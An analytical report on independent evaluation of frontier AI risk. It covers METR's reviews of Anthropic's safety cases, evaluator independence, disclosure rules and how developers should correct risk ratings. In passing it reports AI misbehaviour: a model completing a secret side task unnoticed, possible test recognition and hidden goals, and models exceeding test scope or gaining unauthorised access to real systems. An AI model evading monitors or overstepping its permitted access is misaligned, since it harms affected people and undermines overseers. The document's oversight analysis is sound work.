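METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic similarly says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

Reviewers who take no fee can still have something to gain. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises a standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. One question on its checklist is whether staff work for the company, or a direct competitor, while they are evaluating it. This doesn't cover a pending job offer or a job someone left a month ago. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous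 48 months. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, one of its evaluators was discussing a job there. METR disclosed the talks but could still answer "No" to the checklist's question. Such ties are a reason for caution, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding.

A reviewer's access matters as much as who pays the reviewer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

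Access to private information can change how a reviewer interprets a published number. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed a secret side task unnoticed 18 per cent of the time. It told METR privately that the experiments had flaws and that the true rate was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

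### Who controls what the reviewer publishes

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

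The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. Another source told Reuters that some of the information a company wants to protect can also be needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments over redactions.

Stan (2026) reports the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and sign off on new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose large cuts. According to Reuters' sources, both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

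The terms have varied between assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo agreed with OpenAI in November. The table compares them with the terms of four METR assessments, including *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| Assessment | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR on sabotage risk at Anthropic, March 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | METR reworded one minor point |
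| METR on automated research at Anthropic, May 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Refuse to approve the post | METR changed none of its conclusions |
| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
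| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo has yet to publish its two reports |

A veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it, and so can the hope of being invited back. METR warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR had more freedom in the November assessment, but readers saw less of the evidence and had to trust much of the reasoning behind its main conclusions about risk.

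### How to report METR's two reviews

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's safety argument for Opus 4.6 in the spring of 2026. Both times it agreed with the company's rating and criticised the reasoning behind it, but the criticism was more serious the second time.

The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026. METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating of "very low but not negligible" and its conclusions about all eight routes to catastrophe, five of them fully and three mostly. But it found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of the four main claims and was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide a dangerous goal from the tests. METR thought the model might recognise artificial scenarios, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

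The second was METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not automate research rested mainly on its survey of 16 employees. METR found that the lowest answer employees could give to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at one in a million.

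Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually, and four then chose the lowest option. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted the reply as a "no", so the company's statement that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold was inaccurate. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also objected that AI could create the same dangers by speeding up research dramatically, even without replacing researchers completely.

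METR found that Anthropic's argument did not establish that the risk was "very low", but still agreed with the rating because of other evidence. Readers should therefore judge the risk by that evidence. The argument's failure does not show that the risk is higher than Anthropic claimed, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

A public summary of the March review might read:

METR, an outside evaluator that took no payment, agrees with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage is very low but not negligible. But it found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak, and it isn't sure the tests would have exposed a hidden goal. METR saw the full report. Anthropic could have blocked METR's review but asked only for one minor point to be reworded.

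The May summary should put the failure of the argument first:

METR, an outside evaluator that took no payment, agrees with Anthropic that the risk from automated research is very low, but says Anthropic's report does not show this. METR reached its conclusion for other reasons, including its own tests. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, whose results could not distinguish a small chance from one just under 50 per cent. Anthropic could have blocked METR's review but removed nothing from it.

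The headline "Evaluator confirms AI model is safe" would be wrong for both reviews, and so would "Evaluator rejects Anthropic's safety claim".

The May summary also bears on whether Anthropic had good grounds to release the model. METR's agreement depended partly on months of public use, which nobody could have observed before the release. A risk can turn out to be low even if the company lacked the evidence to know that when it released the model.

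### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably come into contact with a hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the danger to design flaws that had been in the aircraft for decades.

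The Nimrod had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent one would have revealed the danger. Instead, the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the job.

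The project also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ supported the safety case without having read BAE Systems' reports. A public statement could truthfully have mentioned an independent adviser and so reassured readers with a check that hardly took place. A summary should therefore name the reviewer and explain what it did.

METR also gave some weight to the weeks that Opus 4.6 had spent in public use without a major incident. That is reasonable if a clean record is one piece of evidence among several. The mistake with the Nimrod was to let its record replace the search for hazards. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them short and easy to understand. The new name would at least stop readers from assuming that a system is safe before they read the argument.

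### Publishing evidence before auditing claims

Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, thinks much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. An auditor needs a precise claim to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of their AI systems are too broad and imprecise to confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. She wants companies and outside investigators to first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. The industry could then develop shared safety standards and enforce them.

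Cotra expects companies to learn from one another's methods if they publish them in enough detail to copy. Scientists elsewhere could join the debate, and their incentives differ because a catastrophe would harm them but they gain less from rapid progress. Publication would also let people judge the reviewers, since outsiders would find it hard to tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one if they saw only the verdict.

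The staff survey shows how publishing evidence can expose its flaws. Anyone who saw the questionnaire could have noticed that its lowest option covered everything below 50 per cent, but Anthropic gave the questions only to METR. The public learned about the problem more than two months after the company published the survey's result.

Anthropic keeps some evidence private mainly because it could help people misuse a model or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. The company said its redactions to METR's November assessment were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This conflicts with Cotra's hope that rivals will learn from one another, since details that help a competitor copy a safeguard may also help it build a more powerful model.

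These reasons are much stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. A description of a gap in a weapons filter could help an attacker, and a training method could help a rival. Both seem less likely to benefit from knowing how a staff survey was worded, or how many test attempts there were and who wrote them. Cotra accepts that investigators can't publish everything. METR withheld its own prompts and code from a report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

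Publishing evidence doesn't remove the need for a safety case, because regulators and customers still have to make decisions. Most people will never read the raw results, so they benefit only if scientists and journalists read them and somebody then explains what conclusions the results support.

### What developers must tell the public

California has gone furthest in requiring disclosure by law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

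Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The UK has no law specifically for the most advanced AI models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps that the committee wants the government to close.

| | What developers must publish | What they may withhold | Misleading statements |
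|---|---|---|---|
| California | Large developers publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and of outside evaluators' involvement | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable |
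| EU code | Signatories publish summaries of their framework and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | The code does not define them for public summaries, but the AI Act allows fines for misleading information given to regulators on request |
| UK | No AI law requires a public safety summary; the committee wants safety evidence before release and independent checks of safety claims | No AI law sets a rule | General consumer law covers misleading claims and omissions that affect people's choices as customers |

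SB 53 requires developers to describe what kind of information they have removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and to keep the full version for five years. Such a description is more useful if someone who has seen the original can check it. METR did this for the five passages that Anthropic removed from its sabotage report. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It considered all five redactions reasonable overall, but thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

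The ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The misleading statement about the poisoning chatbot would probably fall outside the ban, because it concerned users who might each poison one person. The good-faith exception could also protect a developer who sincerely believed a weak argument. None of these rules requires the developer to tell the public, in plain words, how strong its evidence is.

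### How Britain limits nuclear risk

Even a perfectly honest statement of the risk would not settle whether people should have to live with it. British nuclear regulators have tried to answer that question with numbers. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, the inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable. The HSE did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised in 1992).

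| Chance that a person dies from the activity in a year | How the HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000, for a worker | Intolerable in ordinary circumstances |
| More than 1 in 10,000, for a member of the public | Intolerable in ordinary circumstances |
| 1 in 100,000, for a member of the public near a new nuclear power station | The benchmark that the station should meet |
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |

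A risk between the upper limit and the "broadly acceptable" level is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. The operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The HSE used "tolerable" to mean that people would live with a risk to gain some benefit, provided they were confident someone was controlling it. The term did not mean that they considered the risk negligible or had stopped wanting it reduced.

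These limits protect individuals, so they are a poor guide to disasters that kill many people at once. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has a separate target for accidents that would eventually kill 100 people or more. The yearly chance of such an accident at a site should be below 1 in 100,000, and ideally below 1 in 10 million. Like most of the regulator's numerical targets, this one guides inspectors and is not a legal limit.

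The difference between individual and collective risk would matter even more for AI. Few people live close to a nuclear power station, but an AI system could affect everyone in the country. If it gave each of 70 million people a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed in a year, each person's risk would be at the HSE's limit, but about 7,000 people would die in an average year. At the "broadly acceptable" level of one in a million, about 70 would die.

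In the extreme case, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction would keep each person's risk at the "broadly acceptable" level. That averages 8,000 deaths a year across eight billion people, but extinction would kill everyone at once. A limit on individual risk would treat this the same as 8,000 separate fatal accidents a year. A limit for each developer also wouldn't control the total risk. If ten developers each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 in 10,000.

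AI developers would also struggle to show that they had met such a limit. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year from experience alone would take about 300,000 years of operation without an accident. Nuclear engineers instead estimate accident rates by combining measured failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts, but AI developers have few comparable measurements. A rating of "very low" can't be compared with a limit until someone gives it a number and a time period.

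### Who should set the limits for AI

AI developers currently set most of their own limits on risk. Signatories to the EU code, for example, choose their own criteria for judging whether severe risks are acceptable. Developers know their systems best and can change a limit as soon as they discover a new danger. But they profit from releasing a model, while much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. A developer that sets a strict limit may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

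The Commons committee wants government to decide which risks society should accept, and to answer to Parliament for that decision. Voters could then remove the people responsible, and every developer would face the same limit. But a regulator needs access and expertise to enforce that limit. The UK's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing.

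Outside findings may also have little effect without legal powers to back them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 findings of significant risk by outside evaluators. For 154 of them (86 per cent), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, but the public has no way to tell.

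Citizens should help judge whether the risk is acceptable because they bear it, and because expertise in AI doesn't settle how much danger is worth accepting for a given benefit. Two people can agree that a medical AI system will save 500 lives a year and cause 20 deaths, and still disagree about whether a hospital should use it. Layfield thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of nuclear risk. Critics can reply that people misread small probabilities, that a citizen panel's answer may depend on who chooses the speakers, and that citizens of one country can't consent on behalf of those in another.

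Several projects have asked the public about AI risk but avoided the hardest question. In 2023, the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project worked with OpenAI to ask about 1,000 Americans which AI risks concerned them most. That year, the British organisation Connected by Data also brought together a small People's Panel on AI to follow events around the government's AI Safety Summit. Its members wanted citizens to have a role in governing AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 UK residents for a report published in 2025. Of those surveyed, 72 per cent said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88 per cent thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of a seriously harmful product.

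These results show support for outside control, but none of the projects asked people to set a numerical limit. A panel could help set one by comparing specific options, such as releasing a medical system now or delaying it for a year of further tests, rather than by choosing a probability in the abstract. Its members would see the expected benefits, the possible deaths and the strength of the evidence for each option. Regulators could then turn the panel's choices into limits, and developers would have to show that their systems met those limits.

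## Correcting the statement when the assessment changes

A model that meets a risk limit at release may not meet it six months later, because people find new uses for it, the developer replaces it with a stronger version, or somebody discovers a mistake in the original assessment. Anthropic changed its published rating of one risk several times in 2026, for different reasons, and the public couldn't tell from the rating words alone which reason applied.

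### One rating from February to August

The risk comes from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions. Anthropic called this risk "sabotage" in February and "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August.

| 2026 | Main models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
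| June | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | Very low, corrected from "low" |
| August | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described Mythos Preview as the company's best-aligned model so far. But the company judged the risk higher than before because the model was much more capable than Opus 4.6 and staff let it work with less supervision. It still called the risk "very low," so a summary that quoted only those words would have left out the increase.

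In June, Anthropic corrected a slip in its 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The summary gave the risk as "low", but the section it summarized gave it as "very low", so the company changed the summary to match.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to "low" to reflect greater uncertainty. The Next Web reported that the company attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, but thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Mowshowitz's section-by-section review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes the same words.

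Mowshowitz doubts that the arguments ever supported "very low". One of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. His objection assumes that "low" means the same thing in both places. Anthropic may have meant "very low" to describe only accidental misalignment, since it uses the claim about engineered misalignment to justify concentrating on the accidental kind. Nobody can settle this without numbers. Mowshowitz would call the overall risk "medium".

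Anthropic also had Mythos 5 generate a review of the company's assessment from internal documents and messages, and published that review. According to the review, senior staff had argued both for and against raising the rating.

### How the change reached the public

*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) correctly reported the rise from "very low" to "low" and the link to cybersecurity incidents, but left out Anthropic's view that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Readers could easily have concluded that Anthropic had found its models to be more dangerous, when it had instead become less sure. Axios had also dropped the word "very" in February, so a regular reader would have seen the risk described as "low" both times.

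Other coverage understated the severity of the harm. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) divided the risks into catastrophic harms and "smaller hazards". Three days later, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated the division and put tampering, the risk whose rating had risen, among the smaller hazards. However, Anthropic rates tampering because it could contribute to a catastrophe.

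Explanations can also misstate why a developer has not released a model. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary, stated that Anthropic was withholding Model 2 because it had become more concerned about risk. But the company had told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory models it never intended to release.

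If a company publishes a changed rating without the reason beside it, a journalist with room for one sentence about the change will have to choose or invent a reason.

### Four reasons for a change

A published rating may change because the risk grew, the evidence weakened, an earlier statement was wrong, or the scope changed. The sample sentences below are for the company with the poisoning chatbot. In June, the company estimated that between 0 and 10 in every 1,000 attempts got past the chatbot's refusals.

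| Reason | Model sentence | What readers should do |
|---|---|---|
| The risk grew | "Up to 20 in every 1,000 attempts may now get past the refusals, because users have found a new way to word their requests." | Reconsider how they use the chatbot |
| The evidence weakened | "Our estimate is still 0 to 10 in every 1,000, but we trust it less, because the chatbot may have recognised our test." | Rely less on the estimate |
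| An earlier statement was wrong | "In June we said that a filter checks the answers, but it did not run in our phone app until August." | Go back over decisions that relied on the statement |
| The scope changed | "The new figure includes spoken requests and the June figure did not, so they don't show whether the risk has changed." | Avoid comparing the figures |

Anthropic's April change belongs mainly in the first row and its August change in the second. The August rating also covered different models, so part of that change was in scope. When several reasons apply, the company should state each in a separate sentence.

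Readers can easily miss a change of scope if the label stays the same. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers. In May, the company narrowed it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, to track the threat better, according to Anthropic's policy log (2026). In August, it reported that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Stating only that the models are "below the threshold" would hide the fact that they might well have met the old one.

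### The gap in the weapons filters

The August report also revealed that an earlier statement had been wrong. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and listed its weapons filters among the safeguards. At the time, the filters were not running on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, a gap that lasted eleven months.

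A setting meant for internal use caused the problem by turning off both the filters and the records that would have revealed it. Outside firms had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, and many of those firms could not have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. The company acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these firms. The February assessment had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

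Anthropic later used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search what people had typed in the 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the safeguard tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

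That is reassuring, but how much depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 would have missed. The sample of safeguard tests was also small. By the rule of three, 30 clean transcripts can't rule out problems in up to one in ten of the others. This matters because Anthropic thought a job testing safeguards would have given an attacker the access they needed.

Anthropic now believes that the risk in February was "low". Mowshowitz reports that the company's August rating for biological weapons was also "low, but not negligible". Someone comparing the ratings as originally published would think the risk had risen, but the corrected ratings were low both times. The company also concluded that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were more likely.

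A notice for people who had read the February report might say:

> In February we rated the risk that our models would help someone obtain a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". We now think it was low. From May 2025 to April 2026, our weapons filters did not check conversations on the platforms where about 50,000 people give feedback on our models. We searched those conversations and found no clear misuse, but we may have missed some, and there may be other gaps we don't know about.

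### How far an incident should move a belief

People can dismiss an incident as a one-off or treat it as proof that the whole safety case was worthless. How far they should change their minds depends on how likely they previously thought it was that the underlying problem existed, and how much more likely the incident would be if the problem were real than if it were not.

Suppose a safety case depends on one key assumption, which has a 5 per cent chance of being false. An incident then happens that is ten times as likely if the assumption is false as if it is true. Among 2,000 companies with such a safety case, the assumption would be false at 100 and true at 1,900. If 50 of the 100 have such an incident, so will 95 of the 1,900. The assumption is false at 50 of these 145 companies, so the incident raises the chance that it is false from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent.

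The same calculation in odds is:

5/95 × 10 = 50/95, and 50/(50 + 95) ≈ 34 per cent

The assumption is still more likely to be true than false, but the chance that it is false has grown about sevenfold. If the incident were only twice as likely when the assumption is false as when it is true, that chance would rise to less than 10 per cent.

This can explain why a company might raise a rating while still believing its original argument. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is one in 10,000 if the assumption is true and one in 100 if it is false. Before the incident, the overall chance is about 6 in 10,000. Afterwards it is about 35 in 10,000, nearly six times as high, even though the original argument is still probably right. Anthropic's August decision could make sense for this reason, although the company gave no such figures.

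In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested how well Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. The testers set it a challenge on a simulated network, deliberately gave it internet access and turned off its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

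The incident should greatly weaken the belief that Mythos 5 stays within its limits when breaking them would help it finish a task. It should have less effect on the belief that the model has no hidden long-term goal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the behaviour partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and a model without any hidden goal could behave that way. The test also gives little evidence about ordinary use, because the 21 per cent figure (nine in 43) is a share of cyberattack tests run with the safeguards off.

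Incidents with a common cause shouldn't each get full weight as evidence. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and in September it added a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anyone who multiplied the odds that a safety case was wrong by ten for each incident would go from 5 per cent to near certainty, mostly because they had counted the same mistake four times.

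The incidents cast more doubt on Anthropic's ability to notice problems. Mowshowitz points out that the company found the first three only when it reviewed old tests, after events at its competitor OpenAI. The fourth dated from January.

### Whether admitting an error costs trust

In a 2016 experiment, Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme showed people a scientist's blog post about a study that turned out to have a flaw. Learning about the flaw made readers see the scientist as less expert. But they rated the scientist's integrity and goodwill higher when the scientist admitted the flaw than when another expert pointed it out.

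Later studies of scientists had broadly similar results. Marlene Altenmüller and colleagues found in 2021 that researchers who criticised their own earlier work seemed more trustworthy than those who didn't, and that committing to better methods also helped. Trust in a whole field may be harder to repair. In experiments that Tobias Wingen and colleagues published in 2020, people trusted psychology less after learning that many of its findings had failed to replicate, and explanations and reforms did little to restore it.

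In a 2023 study, Freitag, Nyhan and colleagues found that corrections by news outlets made people's beliefs more accurate but reduced their trust in the outlet. An outlet that cared only about its reputation might therefore leave its errors uncorrected and its readers misinformed.

Whether an apology restores trust also depends on the kind of error. In 2004, Peter Kim and colleagues studied reactions to a job applicant accused of breaking accounting rules. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the offence looked like incompetence, but a denial worked better when it looked like dishonesty. When evidence of guilt emerged later, however, people who had apologised regained more trust than those who had denied the accusation. A company that accidentally leaves a filter switched off looks careless, but it looks dishonest if it knows about the gap and repeats the old claim.

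None of these experiments involved an AI company correcting a claim about safety. The participants had usually just met the source and had lost nothing by believing it, whereas a parent may have relied on a company's claim for months. The scientists also had less obvious financial motives than a company does. A company can choose which errors to admit, so admitting a few may earn it trust while more serious problems stay hidden.

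Mowshowitz's reaction to the August report shows that a reader can come to trust a company more and its claims less. He thought slightly better of Anthropic for revealing embarrassing failures it could have concealed, provided it had not left out the worst ones. But he became less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments. He is one unusually well-informed reader, and most people would need the correction to cover the company's candor and the remaining risk separately.

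### A short correction procedure

1. **Warn readers first.** As soon as the company confirms that a public statement is wrong, it should put a dated warning above that statement and tell people what to do in the meantime. If the details would help an attacker, it can withhold them until it has closed the gap. Anthropic closed the gap in its filters in April, but the public learned of it only on 14 August. A correction should not wait for the next scheduled report.

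2. **Publish the change and the reason.** Within about a week, the company should give the old wording, the new wording and whichever of the four reasons apply. It should say how long the error lasted, whom it affected and whether it changes the rating. If the company doesn't know yet, it should give a date for the next update.

3. **Describe the search.** A count of incidents needs a description of where the company looked. After Anthropic disclosed three incidents, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether it could confirm that there were no others. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. When the company reported the fourth incident, it explained the omission and described a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

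4. **Reach the people who saw the original.** The correction should be as prominent as the original claim. The company should send it to customers, regulators and journalists who repeated the claim, with a one-sentence explanation that they can quote.

5. **Keep the old statement readable.** The original should stay online, marked as out of date and linked to the correction. Anthropic already does something similar for its safety policy, with a dated log, earlier versions and marked-up copies of many changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview also has a clear entry explaining that the company removed a quotation because it came from a different model.

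Even with a log, readers may not learn how much a sentence has changed. On 7 April, the first version of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* said that the company needed to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". Three days later, Anthropic changed this to an achievable path to "significant improvement", and only for the kinds of failure it had identified in Mythos Preview. The log says the edit clarifies which risks the passage covers. It doesn't mention that the company no longer claimed to have an achievable path to keeping risks low, so readers can find this out only by comparing the two versions.
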